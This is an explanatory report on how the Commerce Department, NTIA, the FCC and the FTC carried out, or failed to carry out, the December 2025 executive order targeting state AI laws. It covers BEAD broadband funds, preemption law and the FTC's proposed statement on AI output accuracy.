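# How US agencies carried out the December 2025 order against state AI laws: BEAD, the FCC and the FTC in 2026

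## What the order told agencies to do, and the list of state laws it relied on

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on December 11, 2025 to limit state laws on artificial intelligence. It tells federal agencies to sue over some of those laws, withhold grants from states that have them, and look for federal rules that could override them. Much of the plan depends on a list of "onerous" state laws (the Commerce list) that the Commerce Department had to publish by March 11, 2026. By early December 2026, no announcement of the list from the department or report of it in a major news outlet had surfaced.

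States write most AI rules in the United States because Congress has passed no general AI law. *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (S&P Global Market Intelligence, 2026) cites a count of 145 AI-related state laws enacted in 2025, about 50% more than the year before.

### Why the White House acted

The order followed two failed attempts in Congress to limit state AI laws. In June 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws into that year's budget bill. The Senate Commerce Committee argued for the moratorium in *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, saying that no single state should set the rules for the whole country. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Congress then left similar language out of the annual defense bill. According to McGuireWoods Consulting's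 *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026), that omission prompted the administration to act without Congress.

In the order's opening section, printed in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the administration argues that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. It also says that some states make companies build "ideological bias" into their models and that some regulate conduct beyond their own borders. Trump has linked these complaints to competition with China, saying that a cluttered regulatory field is too risky for an industry spending trillions of dollars. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, says critics in both parties, along with civil liberties and consumer groups, worried that blocking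 state rules would favor companies that already face little oversight.

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is strongest as a reason for Congress to pass a national law. The order reflects this by calling for the administration to work with Congress on one. It presents the agencies' tasks as a stopgap and gives the agencies no new legal power.

### Why an executive order cannot override a state law

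Preemption occurs when valid federal law displaces a state law. Congress can preempt a state law by saying so in a statute, or by passing a statute that the state law contradicts. A federal agency can do it by regulation if Congress has given it that authority. A president acting alone generally cannot. Bullock's *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025) explains that an executive order announces policy and instructs officials, and that this one does not purport to preempt anything. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Tries to Thwart "Onerous" AI State Regulation* likewise notes that preemption by decree, without a clear delegation from Congress, is not a generally accepted practice.

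State AI laws therefore stayed in force the day after the signing. Ryan Thompson, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told S&P Global Market Intelligence that companies complying with a state law should keep doing so until a district court issues an injunction. The order could direct agencies to act against state laws indirectly, through lawsuits, conditions on grants, and agency claims of preemption.

A lawsuit can end a state law outright, but only if a judge agrees that the law is unlawful. One ground the order suggests is the "dormant commerce clause", a doctrine that bars states from unduly burdening trade between states even where Congress has not legislated. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that state laws generally survive this test unless they purposely discriminate against out-of-state businesses. Even advocates of the argument mostly accept that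 the AI laws they dislike do not discriminate in this way. They rely instead on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which allows a court to strike down an even-handed law if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Bullock doubts that the *Pike* argument would work either. The court in *Pike* treated safety legislation separately, and courts usually let legislatures decide whether a safety law's benefits justify its burdens.

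The order's other named ground, conflict with existing federal regulations, is of little use while few of those regulations cover AI. Lawsuits are also slow. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom, who favors a federal standard, pointed out in a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) that lawsuits can tackle only one law at a time.

Grant conditions leave a state's law in force but withhold money if the state keeps it. The order mainly targets the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion grant program created by Congress in 2021. Officials expect about $21 billion to be left over once the states' approved building plans are paid for. The order puts this remainder, commonly called "non-deployment funds", at risk, although some of it will now pay for another round of network building, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Some Remaining BEAD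 Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). Bullock considered the funding provisions the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation, but expected the effect to be uneven, because small conservative states with large rural populations need the broadband money, while California and New York can do without it. An agency may lack the authority to attach such a condition, since Congress sets the terms of grants and did not write BEAD's with AI laws in mind. But the threat of losing money can influence lawmakers before any court rules on the condition. According to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), it led Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills, even though Commerce had not named a single law.

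The last route is through two independent regulators: the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees communications by wire, radio and satellite, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The order calls for the FCC to consider a federal standard that would preempt state disclosure laws, and for the FTC to issue a policy statement explaining how it interprets the law. A policy statement does not normally preempt state law by itself, but a company challenging a state law could cite it in court.

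### What each section requires

| Section | Responsible | Task | Deadline | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Signing (30 days) |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish the Commerce list, including laws to refer to the Task Force | March 11, 2026 | Signing (90 days) |
| 5(a) | Commerce, through its telecommunications agency, NTIA | Issue a notice barring states with listed laws from BEAD non-deployment funds, as far as federal law allows | March 11, 2026 | Signing (90 days), but the bar applies only to states with laws on the Commerce list |
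| 5(b) | All agencies | Assess whether discretionary grants can carry conditions on state AI laws | None | None |
| 6 | FCC chairman | Open a proceeding on whether to adopt a reporting and disclosure standard that preempts conflicting state laws | 90 days after the Commerce list | Publication of the Commerce list |
| 7 | FTC chairman | Issue a policy statement on when federal law preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs | March 11, 2026 | Signing (90 days) |
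| 8 | Two White House advisers, on AI and on science | Draft a recommendation to Congress for a law preempting state AI laws | None | None |

The BEAD notice was due on the same day as the Commerce list, but the order makes a state ineligible only if it has a law "identified pursuant to section 4", the section that requires the list. Without the list, no state is excluded. Broadband Breakfast reported in September that NTIA's guidance on the BEAD money, already late, would still have to specify which states were barred.

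The FCC chairman's 90 days to open a proceeding were to start when Commerce published its list. Had Commerce published on March 11, he would have had until June 9. Without a list, the 90 days never began, so he has missed no deadline, and Jung described the agency as in limbo. The FTC's 90 days ran from the signing of the order, regardless of what Commerce did, and the FTC issued no statement by March 11.

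The Task Force did not need to wait for the list either, because Section 3 lets it challenge any state AI law inconsistent with the administration's policy, listed or not, on any ground the Attorney General thinks sound. The Justice Department created it on January 9, a day early, and was the only agency to meet its deadline, according to WLF. Section 5(b) is similarly broad, covering about a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion the federal government gives state and local governments each year. It invites agencies to consider asking states that already have disfavored laws for a binding promise not to enforce them while the grant lasts.

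The section 8 recommendation came out in March 2026 as a four-page set of priorities for Congress. The order barred it from proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on data centers and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. The child-safety exception limits only what the advisers may recommend to Congress, although some summaries, including ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), treat it as covering the whole order. Nothing in sections 3 or 5 stops the Task Force from suing over a child-safety law or an agency from withholding a grant because of one. The White House has said that it will not target laws protecting children, but the order does not contain that commitment.

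### The Colorado AI Act

The order singles out only one state law, Colorado's SB 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. The Act placed duties on developers, the companies that build certain AI systems, and on deployers, the businesses that use them to make or inform important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. Both had to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, defined as any use of an AI system that results in unlawful differential treatment or impact that disadvantages people with a protected characteristic. Developers and deployers also had to keep extensive records, mostly of their efforts to avoid such discrimination, and make a range of disclosures.

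According to the order, the ban "may even force AI models to produce false results". The order does not explain why, but the reasoning seems to be that a law against unequal impact in practice requires untrue outputs. Suppose a lender's model, trained on accurate repayment records, predicts more defaults in one group than in another. If the lender is liable for the gap, it has a reason to adjust the scores until the gap closes, which may make them less accurate.

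The difficulty is the word "unlawful", which, on Bullock's reading, limited the Act to differences in treatment or impact that some other valid law already prohibited. The Act could therefore call for an altered output only where existing law already did. None of its requirements appears to dictate untruthful outputs. Bullock calls the Act "a pretty bad law" but finds the false-output argument very hard to make plausible. A cautious company might still overcorrect to avoid liability, which is a fair objection to the policy. But that objection does not help the administration much with sections 4 and 7, because they concern state laws that *require* models to alter truthful outputs.

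The Act also had critics in Colorado. Polis, a Democrat, signed it with reservations, warned of a "complex regulatory regime", and later supported federal preemption of state AI laws. At a special session in August 2025, legislators failed to agree on substantive changes and instead moved the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. They replaced the Act in May 2026, before it took effect. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a new federal proposal still singled out the repealed law.

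### The Commerce list

Section 4 gave the Commerce Department wide discretion over which state laws to list as "onerous", a term the order never defines. The test is whether a law conflicts with the policy in section 2, a single sentence in favor of US dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Commerce had to include laws that require models to alter truthful outputs, and laws that may compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. It could decide which other laws to include, and could also name state laws it approved of. Listing a law would not invalidate it, since state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress intervenes, as ZwillGen notes. But it would expose the state to the loss of grants and perhaps to a lawsuit.

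Lawyers and companies spent the winter guessing which state laws would be on the list. Colorado's Act was the obvious candidate. A draft of the order that leaked in November 2025 had also attacked California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety protocols, but the signed version did not mention it. Bullock thought this lowered the chance of the administration targeting SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". Thompson thought Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act was also likely to be listed.

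On February 19, 2026, two Republican members of Congress, Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to include laws from their own states on the list (Evans, 2026). They named the Colorado AI Act, citing a Common Sense Institute estimate that it could eliminate 40,000 jobs by 2030. They also named New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul had signed eight days after Trump signed the order. They objected that it covers models "developed, deployed, or operated in whole or in part" in New York, which would make the state a de facto national regulator. The third law they named was New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers who hire with AI to check their tools for disparate impact. It fits section 4 of the order poorly, since that section refers to state laws and this is a city ordinance,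 as the letter acknowledges. The letter is not evidence of what Commerce decided.

Commerce did not publish the evaluation or the BEAD notice by March 11. On April 24, Axios's *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that Commerce had neither completed nor publicly announced them and had not responded to a request for comment. On June 22, Jung wrote that Commerce "has yet to publish" either one. Later evidence is less direct but suggests that both were still unpublished. At the start of September, the barred states had yet to be named, and on September 30, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that senators from both parties were pressing for the overdue guidance on the broadband money.

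Some websites nevertheless give March 11 as the publication date. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* gives a list that includes the Colorado AI Act and California's SB 53. Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026) describes the same supposed report as one that sorts state regulation into categories and names no states. The two accounts conflict, and neither is consistent with what Axios found six weeks after the supposed release. The laws in the wiki entry don't corroborate it, because commentators had been predicting since the previous autumn that those laws would be listed. A genuine list would also have been hard to miss, because it would have triggered the FCC's deadline and shown states whether billions of dollars were at risk.

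Commerce therefore appears not to have published its list as of early December 2026, almost nine months after it was due. It may have a draft, or may have privately sent the names of laws to the Justice Department, but section 4 calls for a published evaluation, and the BEAD exclusion and the FCC's deadline both depend on its publication.

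## BEAD broadband funds and the FCC disclosure standard

Without a Commerce list, no state has been singled out under the order to lose broadband money. But the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, appears not to have released guidance on non-deployment funds by early December 2026, so no state can plan how to spend them, even if it has no AI laws.

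### Where the $21 billion came from

Congress set the formula for dividing BEAD money among the states. Under the U.S. Code's *Grants for broadband deployment*, each state gets at least $100 million, and a tenth of the total goes to areas where building is expensive. The rest is divided by each state's share of the country's "unserved" locations, mostly homes and businesses without a reliable connection of at least 25 megabits per second. States must put network building first, but they may also pay for mapping, Wi-Fi in apartment buildings, affordable devices, and any other use NTIA considers necessary to the program's goals. Under the original rules, these other uses included telehealth, workforce training and digital literacy, according to StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds*.

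The Trump administration restructured BEAD in June 2025. NTIA's *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (2025) blamed Biden-era requirements for the lack of any construction to date. It dropped the program's preference for fiber-optic cable and made states hold a new round of bidding that favored the cheapest offer, whatever the technology. It also withdrew NTIA's approval for all non-deployment spending.

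The new bids were much cheaper. States now plan to spend about $18.2 billion to reach 3.79 million locations, or roughly $4,800 each, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). After other costs such as planning and administration, about $21 billion is left. NTIA presents this as savings. Democrats in Congress say the administration changed the rules to benefit Elon Musk's satellite service, Starlink.

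Section 5(a) of the order directs NTIA to deny non-deployment funds to states with listed AI laws "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Federal law might not allow NTIA to withhold any of the money. The qualifier also makes the threat hard to assess, as Bullock notes, because nobody outside the administration knows how much NTIA thinks the law lets it withhold.

### NTIA's delays in 2026

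In March 2026, states expected NTIA to issue the general guidance they had wanted since the restructuring on how to use the leftover money, as well as the notice on AI laws that the order required by March 11. NTIA postponed the guidance that month, for the second time, and did not issue the AI notice.

Members of both parties wanted the money released, though not always for the same purpose. In March, three Republican senators, Deb Fischer, Jerry Moran and Susan Collins, urged NTIA to fund another round of building. In the spring, NTIA held listening sessions on other uses, where participants discussed digital literacy, access to devices and the cost of service. On April 27, NTIA administrator Arielle Roth promised guidance within "a few months", as Broadband Breakfast reported in *NTIA To Set Guidance For $21B In BEAD Funds* (2026).

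Roth gave a slightly firmer date, "this summer", at a House subcommittee hearing on June 30, almost four months after the order's deadline. When Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, asked about the AI notice, Roth replied that broadband and AI have a "symbiotic relationship" but that NTIA had made "no final decision", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Matsui objected that Congress had not made broadband money depend on whether a state regulates AI.

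On September 3 NTIA published its Supplemental Deployment Policy Notice, which opened a new building round for locations that the first one had missed. These include places where a provider has defaulted under another broadband program or that newer federal maps show as unserved. NTIA left everything else for "subsequent guidance", as Roll Call reported in *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). A spokesperson said the next day that this notice was the guidance Roth had promised for the summer. Guidance on other uses would wait until NTIA had a better idea of the new round's cost.

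That could take a long time. The table below combines the steps described by Route Fifty's *States can spend leftover BEAD funds to connect missed locations, NTIA says* (2026), the law firm Lerman Senter (2026) and Broadband Breakfast. Its dates assume the process started on September 3 and everyone used the full time allowed.

| Step | Days | Running total | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| State reviews NTIA's list of locations | 30 | 30 | October 3, 2026 |
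| State publishes the revised list | 7 | 37 | October 10, 2026 |
| Providers and others challenge locations | 30 | 67 | November 9, 2026 |
| State decides the challenges | 30 | 97 | December 9, 2026 |
| State runs the bidding | 90 | 187 | March 9, 2027 |
| NTIA reviews the spending plan | 90 | 277 | June 7, 2027 |

A state that uses every window in full will finish later than June 7. The first 30 days start only when a state receives its list from NTIA, and several state officials said on September 4 that the lists had not arrived. The bidding period also starts only after NTIA approves the final list of locations, which adds time not shown in the table. But NTIA could issue its guidance once the bids are submitted, around March, without waiting for the final approvals.

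The new round will also reduce the money available for other uses. Michael Santorelli of New York Law School estimated that it could cover up to about a million locations and cost $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion. An NTIA slide deck put the number of locations at about 477,000. At the first round's average of $4,800 per location, that would cost about $2.3 billion, though remote locations could cost more. These estimates would leave roughly $12 billion to $19 billion. Section 5(a) puts only non-deployment funds at risk, so it probably does not affect money spent on the new round.

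Senators from both parties were still pressing for the rest of the guidance at the end of September. Keith reported that Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, and Collins led a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Roth, and that four other senators signed it. No later guidance on non-deployment uses had appeared by early December.

### California's dispute over broadband rules

NTIA already requires states to stop enforcing some of their own laws in return for BEAD money, but those laws concern internet service. Section 50 of NTIA's *General Terms and Conditions* (2025), which the agency updated in November 2025, a few weeks before Trump signed the order, requires a state to promise not to regulate broadband prices or enforce net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites and apps. The promise protects any company that receives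 BEAD money through the state, along with its affiliates. It applies everywhere the company operates in the state, including areas without BEAD funding.

Section 50 does not cover AI laws, and no heading in the document's table of contents refers to AI. Lerman Senter, StateScoop and Roll Call also don't describe any AI condition in their accounts of the September notice. All three would have had good reason to mention one, because states and broadband companies were watching closely for it.

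California tested the broadband condition in November 2026, when it became the last state to accept its BEAD award, worth $1.4 billion (Johnson, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*, 2026). The state's plan covers 270,571 locations, according to Fierce Network (2026). Neenan's *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (2026) reported that consumer advocates and telecommunications lawyers had urged Governor Gavin Newsom to refuse the money. The advocacy group Public Knowledge estimated that the conditions could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040, more than eleven times the grant. According to Dayen's *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (2026), accepting the money would mean 14 years without enforceable state internet rules.

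In a letter dated November 2, the California Public Utilities Commission accepted the award but reserved the right to challenge the conditions. It argued that it cannot waive its duties under state law or make promises for other California authorities that enforce the same rules. It also said it would sign agreements with broadband companies only if the disagreements were resolved.

NTIA replied that the award terms are the entire agreement and that the letter does not change them. Barbara van Schewick, a law professor at Stanford, likewise said that the letter preserves California's arguments but leaves the terms as they were, according to The Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026). In May, NTIA's *BEAD Subgrantees Protect Your Rights* (2026) had already told companies that section 50 gives them an enforceable contractual right, and that a state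 that alters the required language puts its own award at risk. On November 5, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the letter had not changed the agency's position.

This dispute is not about California's AI laws, and accepting the $1.4 billion did not settle whether NTIA can penalize the state for them. The threatened penalty concerns the money California has not yet received, which is at most about $460 million based on Fierce Network's figure of $1.86 billion for the full allocation.

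The dispute shows how NTIA might introduce an AI condition. The agency added section 50 after states had run their bidding, relying on its power to issue guidance that makes BEAD projects "timely and effective". It argued that net neutrality and price rules raise providers' costs and so make them more likely to default. For an AI condition, NTIA would need a different explanation of how state AI laws interfere with building networks.

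### Can NTIA withhold the money?

According to Bullock, no one knows for sure whether states would win if they sued, but they would have at least a decent chance. They would base their case on four limits on grant conditions.

NTIA can attach a condition about state AI laws to BEAD money only if Congress gave it the authority to do so. BEAD's statute does not mention AI. It allows NTIA to take back awarded money from a state that performs poorly, spends wastefully or fraudulently, or fails in its duties when distributing funds to broadband companies, but not because the state has an AI law. NTIA would have a better argument about money it has not yet released, because it must find a state's proposed spending to be "in the public interest" before approving the state's plan. That phrase is broad, but the statute applies it to the use of the funds, which does not include a state's AI law.

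Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), Congress must also state grant conditions unambiguously so that states know what they are agreeing to. A state cannot knowingly accept a rule against "onerous" AI laws when nobody has defined the word or named the laws. If Commerce published its list before offering the money, states would know which laws it meant, but Congress still would not have stated the condition clearly.

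The condition must also bear some relation to the purpose of the grant. The order claims that a patchwork of AI laws threatens BEAD networks and the growth of AI applications that depend on fast connections. Bullock finds this hard to take seriously, because a law requiring transparency from AI companies would not obviously affect an internet provider's ability to lay cable. Section 50 is easier to defend on this point, since net neutrality rules at least regulate the companies that receive the grants.

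Finally, the federal government may encourage states but not coerce them. Coercion would probably be the hardest argument for states to win. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court found coercion where states stood to lose all their Medicaid funding, which made up more than a tenth of the average state's budget. BEAD's non-deployment funds are a much smaller, one-time sum, and California's $460 million is a tiny fraction of its annual budget. Bullock considers the coercion argument at least somewhat plausible, and it would be stronger for a small rural state.

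A recent case favors the states. In 2025 the Department of Transportation required its grant recipients to cooperate with federal immigration enforcement. A federal court in Rhode Island ruled that November that the department had exceeded its authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause. The ruling came from a trial court, and Bullock noted in December 2025 that higher courts might not uphold it.

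BEAD's statute would make a similar case harder to win. It exempts NTIA's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally lets courts set aside arbitrary agency action. It also allows challenges only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must uphold NTIA's decision unless it finds something like corruption, fraud or misconduct. States could try to avoid that standard by arguing that NTIA had acted outside the statute altogether. Courts sometimes accept this argument, but the exception is narrow, and a state that won might still wait years for its money.

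### Other federal grants under section 5(b)

Section 5(b) extends the threat of losing funds to discretionary grants across the government. It can apply even without the Commerce list, because it also covers states whose AI laws the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force has challenged. Agencies must consult the White House's AI adviser, a role David Sacks held when Trump signed the order. Bullock thought this consultation might make agencies slightly more willing to withhold money, but doubted that one busy official could meaningfully review every agency's response.

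How much money is at risk depends on the wording of each grant program's statute. Congress gave some agencies so much discretion that they may be able to refuse a grant for almost any reason. Bullock still expected most discretionary grants to be safe, because Congress did not create them with state AI laws in mind. BEAD's protections against lawsuits do not cover these other programs, so the Rhode Island ruling is a better guide to how a challenge might fare. Bullock also warned that it could take many months to learn which grants were in danger.

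### The FCC disclosure standard

Section 6 of the order calls for the FCC to open a proceeding on whether to replace state disclosure rules with a national standard. Likely targets include California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The FCC normally takes public comment and its commissioners vote before any rule takes effect, so opening a proceeding would not itself displace any state law.

The FCC was considering state AI laws before the order. After the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 raised the possibility of FCC preemption, the agency's chairman, Brendan Carr, said it was "taking a look" at whether the Communications Act gave it that power. In September 2025 the FCC opened an inquiry into state and local barriers to building wired networks, which included questions about AI laws. About two dozen state attorneys general wrote to the agency in December 2025 to oppose preemption.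 Without the Commerce list, the order's deadline for the FCC never started, but nothing in section 6 prevents Carr from acting earlier.

The main obstacle is that the FCC has no clear authority over AI. The Communications Act gives the agency power over telecommunications services, and a chatbot is not a telecommunications service even if people reach it through one. Bullock adds that the FCC has never claimed significant authority over AI development. When the Biden administration tried to make AI developers report on their most advanced models, it used a different agency and the Defense Production Act. Bullock knows of no comparable power that would let the FCC require such reports.

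Supporters of preemption could point to section 253 of the Communications Act, which directs the FCC to preempt state requirements that effectively prohibit a company from providing telecommunications service. Phone and internet companies use AI to run their networks, so a sufficiently burdensome state AI law might qualify. But this argument would at most protect telecommunications companies from certain AI rules. It would not justify the national disclosure standard for AI developers that section 6 of the order asks the FCC to consider.

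The FCC lost on a similar question in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), when a federal appeals court struck down its attempt to block all state net neutrality laws. The FCC had given up its main authority to regulate broadband providers, and the court held that the agency could not bar states from regulating in an area where it lacked authority itself. To preempt state AI disclosure laws, the FCC would therefore probably have to claim the power to regulate AI developers, which would be awkward for an administration that wants less AI regulation. Future commissioners could use the same power to impose stricter rules.

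Courts have also become less willing to accept such claims. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Under the Court's "major questions" doctrine, an agency also needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance, and a national rule for AI developers would very likely be one of them.

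Even some supporters of preemption think the FCC is the wrong way to get it. Lawrence Spiwak, whom Bullock calls a staunch supporter, reviewed the statute and the case law and found it "highly unlikely" that the agency would succeed. Harold Feld of Public Knowledge essentially agrees. Their agreement is fairly strong evidence that the problem lies in the Communications Act, which only Congress can change.

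## The FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy

The FTC is better placed than the FCC because it already has the power to sue AI companies that deceive their customers. Section 7 of the order called for the FTC to explain when that power overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. On July 1, 2026, 112 days after the order's deadline, the agency voted 2–0 to seek public comment on a proposed policy statement. It appears not to have issued a final version by early December.

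The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on July 7, under docket number FTC-2026-0859. In a press release, the FTC (2026) gave the public until July 31 to comment. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, asked businesses and consumers about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". The docket showed 40 comments by late July, and several of the main advocacy groups filed on the last day.

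Agencies seldom ask for comments on policy statements. The law firm BCLP (2026) called the request "curious" because such statements are normally an agency's least binding form of guidance. Szóka, Jung and Boulton note in *Comments of TechFreedom* (2026) that TechFreedom, a think tank, had asked in March for a comment period.

### How the FTC defines deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Since 1983 the FTC has used a three-part test for deception: there must be a representation, omission or practice by a company, it must be likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably under the circumstances, and it must be material, meaning that it bears on the consumer's decisions.

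The FTC has already applied this test to AI companies. Three digital-rights groups list several cases in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF* (2026). DoNotPay claimed that its chatbot could replace a lawyer, and Workado misrepresented the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text. Both companies made specific claims about what their products could do, and the FTC could check them. The proposed statement would extend the test to the aims a developer builds into a model.

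### The FTC's argument

The FTC starts its argument with advertising, saying that AI companies have told customers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems are meant to produce the best output that technology and resources allow. It quotes Anthropic's description of its model Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", as PPC Land (2026) reported. The FTC concludes that consumers expect accuracy unless a company tells them otherwise.

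To show how much people trust these systems, the FTC cites a figure that users accept AI outputs without further fact-checking more than 90% of the time. The figure comes from a Forbes column about Anthropic's research. It is evidence that people rely on the answers, but it doesn't show what they believe the developer was trying to achieve. The three digital-rights groups point out that the FTC cites no survey of consumer expectations. They add that the slogans the FTC quotes make different promises, which suggests that consumers can tell the products apart.

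The FTC then argues that a company probably deceives users, whatever its motive, if it secretly steers outputs toward aims they did not request and would not expect. Its example is a developer that trains a model to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" when answering factual questions.

The FTC is targeting deliberate design choices that companies hide. Ordinary mistakes, often called hallucinations, do not count as steering, although a company could still be liable for misrepresenting how often they happen. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the FTC also accepts that AI systems legitimately balance accuracy with goals such as brevity and clarity.

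A company can therefore avoid liability by disclosing the choice. The disclosure must be prominent enough to change what users expect, and a line in the terms of service would not be enough. The further a system departs from normal expectations, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be.

The FTC argues that a developer that secretly alters outputs is deceiving people even if it does so to comply with a state law. The FTC Act does not expressly preempt state laws, so the agency relies on implied preemption, in which a state law has no force where it conflicts with a federal one. It says that a state law requiring an AI company to deceive consumers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5 and is "impliedly preempted" to that extent.

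The FTC's main example is the Colorado AI Act, which the state had already replaced. In a footnote, the agency says the new version "poses many of the same concerns". According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the agency appears to worry that developers could be liable for their customers' discriminatory use of a product and might quietly alter its outputs to protect themselves.

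Few lawyers would dispute that a state law requiring deception conflicts with a federal ban on deception, but it is harder to find a state law that requires it.

### Could a hiring tool comply with both laws?

Suppose a company sells software, trained on employers' past performance ratings, that ranks job applicants by how well they are likely to perform. Tests show that the software ranks women lower, largely because it penalizes gaps in employment. To reduce its risk under a state anti-discrimination law, the company stops the software from considering those gaps. The rankings now match later performance ratings 78% of the time, down from 80%.

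If the company keeps advertising the most accurate rankings possible without mentioning the change, the FTC has a plausible case. The advertising is a representation, a reasonable employer could believe it, and accuracy is a large part of what the employer is paying for.

Now suppose the company tells employers, in its sales material and beside every ranking, that the tool ignores employment gaps to reduce discrimination and that this slightly lowers its predictive accuracy. Because employers know this, the company has not deceived them, and it has kept the adjustment it made for the state law. The law firm Steptoe also identifies clear, persistent disclosure as at least one way to comply with both the FTC Act and a law like Colorado's.

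The company could avoid most of the conflict that the FTC describes by disclosing the adjustment. If it broke federal law, it did so by hiding the adjustment, and the state never told it to hide anything. A state law would create a real conflict if it required the adjustment and prohibited the company from disclosing it. But according to Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, the FTC has not identified a state law that requires deception. EPIC points out in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that many state AI laws instead require companies to tell consumers more.

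The FTC could fall back on a broader kind of implied preemption. Courts sometimes set aside a state law that obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve, even if a company can obey both that law and federal law. Arnold & Porter suggests the FTC might argue that Colorado's law makes hidden distortion more likely, because it pushes developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully. This argument is weaker, since the FTC could sue a company that hides an alteration and leave the state law in place.

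The argument would be more convincing if no realistic disclosure could satisfy the FTC, but the proposal leaves this uncertain. For instance, Arnold & Porter says it is unclear whether it would be enough for a company to state that it designs its outputs to comply with anti-discrimination law. A court might hesitate to strike down a state law because of this uncertainty, since the FTC could remove much of it by explaining what it would accept.

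The example also assumes that reducing discrimination makes the tool less accurate. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes this, citing more than a decade of research on AI systems. If managers gave women unfairly low ratings, the original tool was good at predicting unfair ratings. Removing the employment gaps could make it better at identifying good workers, even though its match with those ratings fell from 80% to 78%.

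The FTC also considers the expectations of people on whom a company uses an AI system, so job applicants' expectations matter as well as employers'. EPIC argues that applicants reasonably expect companies to follow civil rights law. If so, the unadjusted tool would be more likely to mislead them than the adjusted one. EPIC cites a poll in which 75% of respondents supported making companies prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. The poll measured what people want, which may differ from what they expect, but the FTC has no survey of expectations either.

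### Can the FTC preempt a state law?

EPIC mainly objects that the FTC cannot preempt state AI laws with a policy statement. It argues that only Congress can make that choice, and that Congress has refused to pass a moratorium. The FTC's best answer is that Section 5 is already federal law and can displace a conflicting state law without any statement from the agency, so the FTC is not claiming a new power.

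That answer is sound, but it still requires an actual conflict. The only case the FTC cites in its discussion of preemption, *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), gives the agency little support. In that case, the Supreme Court blocked a Michigan law that made interstate gas pipelines get state approval before issuing long-term securities. As Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF explain, Congress had given a federal regulator comprehensive control over interstate wholesale gas rates and facilities. Section 5 is a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices and gives the FTC no comparable control over the design of AI. In its March letter, TechFreedom (2026) noted that state laws against unfair or deceptive practices have long remained valid alongside Section 5, unless the two cannot both stand.

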